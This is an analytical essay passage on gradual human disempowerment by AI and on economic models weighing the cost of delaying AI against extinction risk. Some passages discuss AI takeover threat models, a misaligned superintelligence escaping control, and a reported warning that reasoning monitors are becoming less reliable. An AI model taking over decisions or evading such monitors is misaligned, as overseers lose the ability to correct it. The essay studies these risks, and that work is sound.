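Oil states, however, still need workers. In late 1978, strikes in the Iranian oil fields cut off much of the Shah's revenue and helped bring down the monarchy. If AI firms employed hardly anyone, their workers could not do the same. Norway has also kept taxing wages heavily, so its government has never depended on oil as much as the government in the example depends on AI.

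### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can influence one another for bad purposes as well as good ones, so they may not keep each other in check. If companies stop needing workers, for example, voters can tell the government to regulate companies. But for decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same with far more money, and they would also own the tools that many people use to get their news and form opinions. If this won them lighter regulation, they could automate more work and earn more money to spend on influence.

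A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. The government in the example could tax AI firms and pay every citizen a generous income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Similarly, people worried about manipulative AI-generated media might ask the government to control it, which would give officials more power over what citizens hear.

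The cultural part of the argument has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues offer one small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona named Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Machines had helped preserve a piece of culture because they could reproduce it easily. But Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating, so the example doesn't show that culture can develop without a human audience.

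The argument that progress could take control away from people has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. The paper stresses that the first step does not guarantee the last. There is good evidence that competition encourages firms to delegate work to AI, but the claim that people will become unable to reverse this is still a forecast.

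### Why aligning each system would not be enough

Gradual disempowerment has no single agent behind it and no defining event, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out. This leaves no particular agent to stop, whereas someone might detect a takeover and stop the AI systems behind it.

Good alignment would do a lot to prevent an AI takeover, but people could still lose control gradually. For example, two freight companies might have AI systems that do exactly what their owners intend. One owner insists that a person approve every major decision. The other doesn't, so that company responds to customers faster and charges less. The cautious owner must drop the rule or lose the business. If the same thing happens among banks, newspapers and armies, people could end up making few important decisions anywhere. Most of the owners may dislike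 this result, even though their AI systems did what they intended.

A defender of alignment could answer that a well-aligned AI system would warn its owner where the competition was leading, and might help rival companies negotiate a rule that bound them all. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. This is a good reason to think alignment would help, but a warning is not enough by itself. Governments in an arms race usually know they are in one, and each still hesitates to stop first. Some owners would also profit from the change and would instruct their systems to resist any agreement. The outcome therefore depends on whose intentions the systems serve and on whether those people can cooperate.

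### The "silent consensus"

Many people who build AI apparently expect something like this to happen. In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, called their expectation a "silent consensus". The published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), appeared on OpenAI's website in November as a statement of his own views. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told the audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly runs companies and governments. In his view, people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

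Ball rejects the consensus, saying "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He also thinks those who hold it have overestimated how fast AI will displace people. He argues that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment, and much more human disempowerment in general, than there is now.

This is a fair point against confident forecasts, though it compares the present with what unnamed people would have said. It is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only later, before machines can do everything. A healthy labour market halfway through automation would therefore look much like one in a world where people remained necessary.

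According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball conceded that society might have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones. One possible reason comes from the argument about gradual disempowerment. A liberal society normally lets anyone start a business and lets customers buy from whichever business they prefer. If companies with no people in them kept winning under those rules, citizens could keep control only by limiting what such companies may own or do. Kulveit and colleagues list limits of this kind among the possible defences. Without them, a society would formally keep its economic freedoms but might lose the ability to govern itself.

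Ball's team at OpenAI studies how a free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. Its blog opened in August with Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which begins with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power. Madison worried that written limits on government would mean little unless each branch had the means to defend itself. The same worry applies to citizens who keep their legal rights after their labour and taxes no longer matter. Ball hopes people will use AI to expand their own abilities instead of surrendering control to it, but competition would have to leave them room to do so.

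### Does a slow pace protect control?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why displacement might be slow. It distinguishes inventing new AI methods from turning them into products, deciding to adopt those products, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a dramatic advance in the laboratory may take a long time to change how a hospital or a court works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades.

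Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organizational change to set the pace of its effects. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will simply remove human and organizational obstacles. The management consultant Mark Neely relays their medical example in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026). AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so it makes sense to ask whether trials could be redesigned.

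Continued progress could take control away from people even if it happens slowly. Kulveit and colleagues never assumed a sudden leap, and a process that takes forty years can end in the same place as one that takes four. Slow change may even meet less resistance, since no single step looks important enough to fight over.

But Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with them about more than speed. They expect people and organisations to stay in control even when AI is far more advanced than it is today, and supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and the main premise of gradual disempowerment is false. So the disagreement is largely about whether human supervision will remain worth paying for.

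In the 2000s, teams of human chess players and computers could beat computers playing alone, but the programs later became so strong that human partners added little. Passenger jets, by contrast, have flown mostly on autopilot for decades but still carry two pilots. Competition hasn't removed the second pilot, because regulators require every airline to have one. Human supervision can therefore survive after it stops being the cheapest option, if the rule requiring it covers all competitors. Such a rule is harder to arrange between countries that see each other as military rivals.

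A slow pace would help most if it gave institutions time to adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), where C<sub>AI</sub>(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C<sub>control</sub>(t) is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, even if both grow slowly. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure either term and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate. The formula is still a useful reminder that the speed of AI progress matters relative to the speed of society's response.

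The obstacles that delay the use of AI can also delay the response to it. A department might start using an AI system in a week, while the law that governs it takes years to change. Kapoor and colleagues seem to accept part of this. They say that institutions need serious reforms and that resilience should become central to managing AI risks, which is a less complacent position than the phrase "normal technology" might suggest.

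A long transition also leaves more time for something to interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If AI stopped improving while people were still essential to power grids, courts or armies, those people would keep considerable bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment would happen only if AI replaced people in most of the positions where they could still refuse to cooperate.

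### What current figures can show

If people were gradually losing control, economic statistics might give some warning. One traditional measure is labour's share of US output, which falls gradually from roughly 60% towards zero in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A fall in labour's share of income would matter because it would show the economy relying less on payments to workers. But the share also fell in the early 2000s, long before companies used language models, so AI need not be the cause. The share also doesn't measure who makes decisions. Most of the income that doesn't go to employees goes to human owners, so a fall is more direct evidence of inequality among people than of power passing to machines. A stable share would not be very reassuring either if wages rise in the early stages of automation, as they do in the model that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

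Figures on firms' use of AI measure how far it has spread, so they partly test Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations set the pace. But they are a poor measure of how much authority firms give AI. A bakery that asks a chatbot to write its advertisements and a bank that lets AI approve loans without review each count as one user.

AI's share of the work inside AI companies may be the most important of these figures, because that work produces the next generation of AI. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a website critical of the industry. If the days are comparable, the agents do about three-quarters of the total work.

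Even so, engineers who set the goals, understand the results and can reject them are still in control, just as an editor controls a newspaper without writing most of it. They would lose some of that control if they had too much code to check and approved it unread. The ratio itself is less worrying than an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on the same day as the announcement. He warned that one of the company's main safety tools, which monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work, was becoming less reliable. He added that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

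Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures of human control, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in writing and applying laws. It would also help to know how often people overrule an AI system's recommendations, and whether they do so for good reasons. An organisation could learn more by running an important service without AI for a week. If the staff managed, they could probably take the job back, and if not, the organisation would still have time to hire and train people.

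## What does slower progress cost?

If technological progress slowed, people would go on dying of diseases that better medicine might cure, and many would stay poor for longer. Anyone who argues for slowing progress to keep people in control has to weigh these losses against whatever the delay would achieve.

### The case for speed

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the possible benefits of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His main prediction, which *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes, is that AI could let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, to about 75, and Amodei thinks it could double again. He also expects AI to help treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries, though he says sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort.

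Faster growth could matter as much as medicine. A country with an average income of $2,000 would take about 41 years to reach $10,000 if incomes grew by 4% a year, but only 17 years if they grew by 10%. Someone who is 30 today would be 71 by then at 4% growth and 47 at 10%.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the broadest claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), that more technology can solve any material problem. He gives the Green Revolution as the solution to starvation and vaccines as the solution to pandemics. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, most of the loss from delay would fall on the public rather than on AI companies. Andreessen concludes that any slowdown of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder."

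A regulator who asks for another year of trials on a new drug does not murder the patients who die in the meantime, even if the drug turns out to work. But the regulator should have taken those deaths into account when deciding to ask for the extra year.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, makes a more careful argument. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases the case for speed on billions of people alive today, who would get better medicine, higher incomes and a wider choice of products. People sometimes ask him why he doesn't focus on the next few billion years instead. He replies that hardly anyone asks this outside debates about AI. (Barnett also thinks AI systems may have moral claims of their own, which is a separate argument.)

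### A break-even calculation

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, but might kill everyone instead. A year's delay would then mean 62 million more deaths, so it would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

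For example, a delay that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% saves 82 million lives on average, a net gain of 20 million. If it lowers the risk only to 4.5%, it saves 41 million, a net loss of 21 million. The break-even point falls if AI would prevent only some of the deaths:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points |
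| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| 25% | 15.5 million | 0.19 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.008 points |

New treatments would take years to reach patients after AI discovered them. If this took ten years, developing the AI a year later would still delay every cure by a year. The delay would be shorter if people used the extra year to remove other obstacles, for instance by reforming clinical trials.

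Counting lives also gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. This is reasonable if AI would restore everyone to youth, because both would then lose the same long future. But if AI would give the average dying patient only ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would be roughly a quarter as high.

In the other direction, AI might reduce dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If these carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would eliminate that risk, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about another 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

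The calculation is simple, but nobody can measure the risk from AI to within a percentage point, let alone how much a year's delay would reduce it. The reduction depends partly on how people use the time. A year's delay could easily be worthwhile if it is spent on intensive safety research, but it might achieve nothing if laboratories simply wait.

### *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a far larger group, the people who might live if humanity spread beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. By one estimate, advanced technology could use each star's energy to run 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second. Simulating a human mind might take 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the supercluster could support about 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If each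 life lasts a century, every second of delay loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. If there were instead only ten billion biological people around each star, and no simulated minds, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving a little late would lose only a tiny fraction of what they could offer, while extinction would lose all of it. If the resources last a billion years, 1% of their value equals ten million years of use. Bostrom therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers now typically use that term for the loss if humanity fails to expand,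 rather than the loss from expanding late.

The 10-million-year figure depends on valuing a distant life as much as a present one. If a life counted 1% less for each year further in the future, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total value, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of only about a year. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because it is hard to see why suffering should matter less for happening later. But it is also hard to act on a theory in which almost everyone who matters may never exist.

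### Whose lives count?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so extinction harms the people it kills but not the generations that would have followed them. On an impersonal view, the loss of those generations is bad too, and usually much worse than the deaths.

How long people should wait depends heavily on which of these views they take. In the break-even example, which counts only people alive today, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 16 months. In *Astronomical Waste*, the same reduction justifies a delay of more than 10 million years.

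Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, but someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also lists the point that the person-affecting view favours speed.

### *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*

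More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analysed the person-affecting view in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation isn't safe either, but the patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, if the wait isn't too long.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch doesn't kill everyone, people would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years of life. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life,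 the limit drops to 33%.

The second model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

where p<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before launch and m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the result is negative, the model recommends launching immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, gives these waiting times:

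| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% down to 45%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, there may be little point in waiting.

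Bostrom then adds complications. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, giving later years of life 3% less weight per year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the longer they live, it goes back up to 8.4 years. A launch after 8.4 years would still have a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

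The formula has a weakness that makes short delays look too costly. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means that about 205 million people die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. In reality, most people die old, so fewer die during a short delay. If the actual death rate of about 0.76% replaces 1 in 40, the recommended wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. (It would be closer to ten if the formula allowed for today's population getting older.)

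This matters less in the more complicated versions, where impatience for the benefits also shortens the wait. Bostrom tried one of them with a death rate of only 1 in 1,400 during the pause, and most of the recommended pauses were still about six years or less.

### When to pause

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive during that pause, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them.

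In one scenario, the technology is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%. If people could also choose when the technology arrived, the best plan would be to skip the five years and pause for 16 months. These results depend largely on the assumption that safety research will suddenly speed up, which nobody can test in advance.

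The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old or someone seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore tends to favour an earlier launch. But if medicine began to slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

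He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less careful countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, since that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

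### Objections to the model

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. In the discussion on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

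The evidence on what people want is mixed. Another commenter cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, but that more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Even a little concern for future generations changes the results considerably. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait before launch rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%. I find this the most damaging objection because it only requires people to want their grandchildren to have children, not to accept a theory about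 trillions of unborn people.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but most people would have no say in whether superintelligence is built. Bostrom replied to a similar objection on LessWrong that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is fair, but a patient who refuses surgery risks only their own life, whereas superintelligence that goes wrong would kill people who refused it as well as those who agreed.

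The model also assumes that a successful launch helps everyone. Commenters pointed out that the rich might keep life extension for themselves, or that whoever controlled the AI might force other people into permanent servitude. Such servitude may be worse than an ordinary death, so someone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to wait even if extinction is unlikely.

### When the loss is control

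Both papers measure success mainly by how many people live, how long they live and how well. The calculations in *Astronomical Waste* give a galaxy full of happy people the same value whether they govern themselves or an AI governs them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching a superintelligence counts as a success if people live for centuries in good health, even if they can never remove the system that looks after them.

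The first model in Bostrom's later paper could include control by counting each year of life without it as less valuable, but this would hardly change the result. If losing control made a year of life only half as good, launching would still be worth up to a 94% chance of extinction. If it made a year only a tenth as good, the figure would be 71%. In this model, longevity can outweigh almost any other loss because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

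Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised Klein's worry on LessWrong, saying that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could explain the world better. But people can understand a decision and still have no power to change it.

The plan to pause just before deployment also depends on human control. Someone has to be able to hold back a finished, enormously valuable system for months, and to keep holding it back if it fails its safety tests. If companies and governments depend on AI by then, they may be less able to do this than they are now.

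The break-even calculation can include control if people are willing to say how bad losing it would be. Suppose a permanent loss of control would be half as bad as everyone dying. To make up for 62 million deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of that loss by about 1.5 percentage points. If the loss would be only a tenth as bad as everyone dying, the delay would have to reduce the chance by about 7.5 points. Someone who values control only for its results would not accept even a day's delay to prevent an AI that governed well from taking control.

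## How much risk would the gains justify?

The calculations about delay mostly count lives and years of life. But AI might also make people far richer, and economists have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction those gains would justify. Their answers range from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from how much they think extra money helps people who already have plenty.

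The best-known model is by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI would raise consumption per person by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it would carry a 1% chance of human extinction. People can use the AI for as long as they like and then switch it off, keeping the standard of living they have reached.

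One more year of use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. People should therefore stop when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c a year, which measures how good such a life is, with death set at 0. The extra utility per unit of added consumption is u′(c), the growth rate is g, and the yearly risk of extinction is δ.

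Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption. Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. Because the ratio of six is below ten, Americans should start using the AI and continue until they are rich enough for the ratio to reach ten.

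How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Jones gets these results:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
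|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With logarithmic utility and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall for a rise in living standards about as large as the gap between the poorest countries and the United States. If the yearly risk is 2%, it outweighs the benefits from the start, and people should not use the AI at all in any row of the table. Jones says both percentages are "completely made up."

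### Why the curvature of utility matters

A simpler example (my own illustration, not one of Jones's) shows why risk aversion changes the answer so much. Set death at 0 and present life at 6 units, and suppose that AI would either raise everyone's consumption 50-fold or kill everyone. The highest chance of death worth accepting is

p = 1 − U(before)/U(after)

With logarithmic utility, U(after) is 6 + ln 50 = 9.91, so p is about 39%. With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. U(after) is then 7 − 1/50 = 6.98, and p is about 14%.

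A 50-fold rise is between five and six doublings. With logarithmic utility, each doubling adds 0.69 units, however rich people already are, so a large enough rise in wealth could outweigh almost any danger. With risk aversion of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 units, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so any number of doublings adds at most 1 unit in total. People whose lives are worth 6 units would be risking all 6 to gain at most 1 more.

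Jones considers the extreme case, a "singularity" in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. With risk aversion of 2, they should accept no more than a 7.1% risk of extinction. In my example, the limit would be about 14% even if consumption became infinite. Jones's limit is half that because he assumes consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, so people would get much of the benefit anyway, only later.

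Most economists who model these choices think risk aversion is above 1, and they commonly assume 1.5 or 2. But the estimates come from ordinary decisions about things like saving and work. They are weak evidence about what a 50-fold rise in consumption would be worth, because hardly anyone has experienced one.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk of extinction at the moment they adopt AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite, and AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

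| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At risk aversion of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while doubling the length of life raises it by 24 points. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life in this model is worth as much as any other year. Longer lives and extinction are also measured in the same units, since both change how many years people live. Bostrom's timing model favours early launches for much the same reason.

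Caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious about AI. If AI only makes people richer, those who give the future more weight should accept less risk of extinction, because they have more to lose. If AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds that they should accept more risk, even above 90% in one case. That figure is so high partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. But even if the number of births stayed fixed, someone who valued future years as much as present ones would accept a 50% chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

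The 50% figure depends on the second century of life being as good as the first. If people valued it only half as much, the figure would fall to 33%. The figure also depends on ordinary medicine not achieving the same thing a few decades later.

### Putting control into the calculation

All of these gambles risk extinction. In Klein's button thought experiment, nobody dies, and both the riches and the loss of control are certain. The same example can cover this case if we suppose that losing control lowers utility by a fixed amount, whatever people's income. Pressing the button is then worthwhile only if the riches add more utility than the loss of control takes away.

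With logarithmic utility, the riches add 3.91 units, so people should press only if control is worth less than about 65% of the value of present life. With a risk aversion of 2, the riches add 0.98 units, and the limit falls to about 16%.

A loss of 16% of the value of a life is easier to imagine as a loss of income. At risk aversion of 2, losing 0.98 units is about as bad as losing half of today's income. Someone who would rather live on less than half their income than give up control for good should therefore not press the button. With logarithmic utility, they should refuse only if they would rather live on less than a fiftieth of their income. So a fairly ordinary attachment to self-government could be enough to refuse the riches at risk aversion of 2, but it would take an extreme attachment with logarithmic utility.

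Longer lives again favour pressing the button. If it also doubled everyone's lifespan, the limit at risk aversion of 2 would rise from 16% to 66%. With logarithmic utility, pressing it would be worthwhile even for someone who valued control as much as everything in their present life. Klein's button offers cures as well as wealth, and on these numbers the cures are the stronger reason to press it.

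If the button also risked extinction, its gains would justify a smaller loss of control. With a 10% chance of killing everyone, people with risk aversion of 2 should press it only if control was worth less than about 5% of present life. Someone who considers each danger separately might accept both, even though the gains are too small to justify them together.

### A planner who would accept almost no risk

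In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity.) Their answer is far stricter than Jones's.

They model an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect explosive growth only if AI also takes over the most important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. "Takeover" here means any irreversible loss of these decisions to AI, including one that people agree to.

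They break p(doom) down into four probabilities:

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Such an AI arrives with probability p<sub>1</sub>, takes over with probability p<sub>2</sub> and is misaligned with probability p<sub>3</sub>. An AI that starts out aligned can still lead to disaster if it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change, which has probability p<sub>4</sub>. If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%.

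In the main case, risk aversion is 1.5, growth after takeover is 30% a year instead of 1.75%, and the discount rate is 3% a year. The planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain eventually, the planner should go ahead only if it was at least 196 years away. The acceptable immediate risk rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

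Curvature explains only part of this strictness. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a minimum at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar. At risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, but Jones puts it at six times. If I use Jones's figure in their main case and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% is therefore poor evidence that the gains from AI could justify almost no risk.

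Their other main conclusion, that the world spends too little on AI safety, doesn't depend on high risk aversion. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even after that cut, 30% growth would return people to their original level of consumption in about seven years. They cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending could be many times higher and still be far below what the planner would choose.

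### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

These models treat a world without advanced AI as safe, or at least as no more dangerous than before. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the fact that people already have dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If progress stopped and the yearly risk of a catastrophe stayed at 0.1%, civilization would have about a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

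Faster progress could reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose civilization has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%, but if progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, it is about 5%. Speed helps only if the world eventually becomes safe, because if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is.

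Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make the world safe. In their model, new technology makes the world more dangerous, but people can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Poor societies choose not to, because they need the consumption. Richer societies lose less by giving some up and have better lives to protect, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and many have described pollution the same way. If risk aversion is above 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough for civilization to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

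They simulate this with growth of 2% a year, risk aversion of 1.5 and a yearly risk of 0.1% today. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points. If the faster route added a one-off risk of just over 1%, it would cancel the gain.

AI might well add such a risk. The argument for speed works best when the danger comes from living with a technology, as with nuclear weapons. Moving faster doesn't necessarily help if the danger comes from developing the technology, as in Jones's model. A misaligned superintelligence that escaped control soon after its makers switched it on would be a danger of this kind. A civilization that is going to conduct a series of dangerous experiments faces the same total risk whether it finishes them in ten years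 or a hundred, unless it can make them safer or skip some. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when the danger comes from development, acceleration can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

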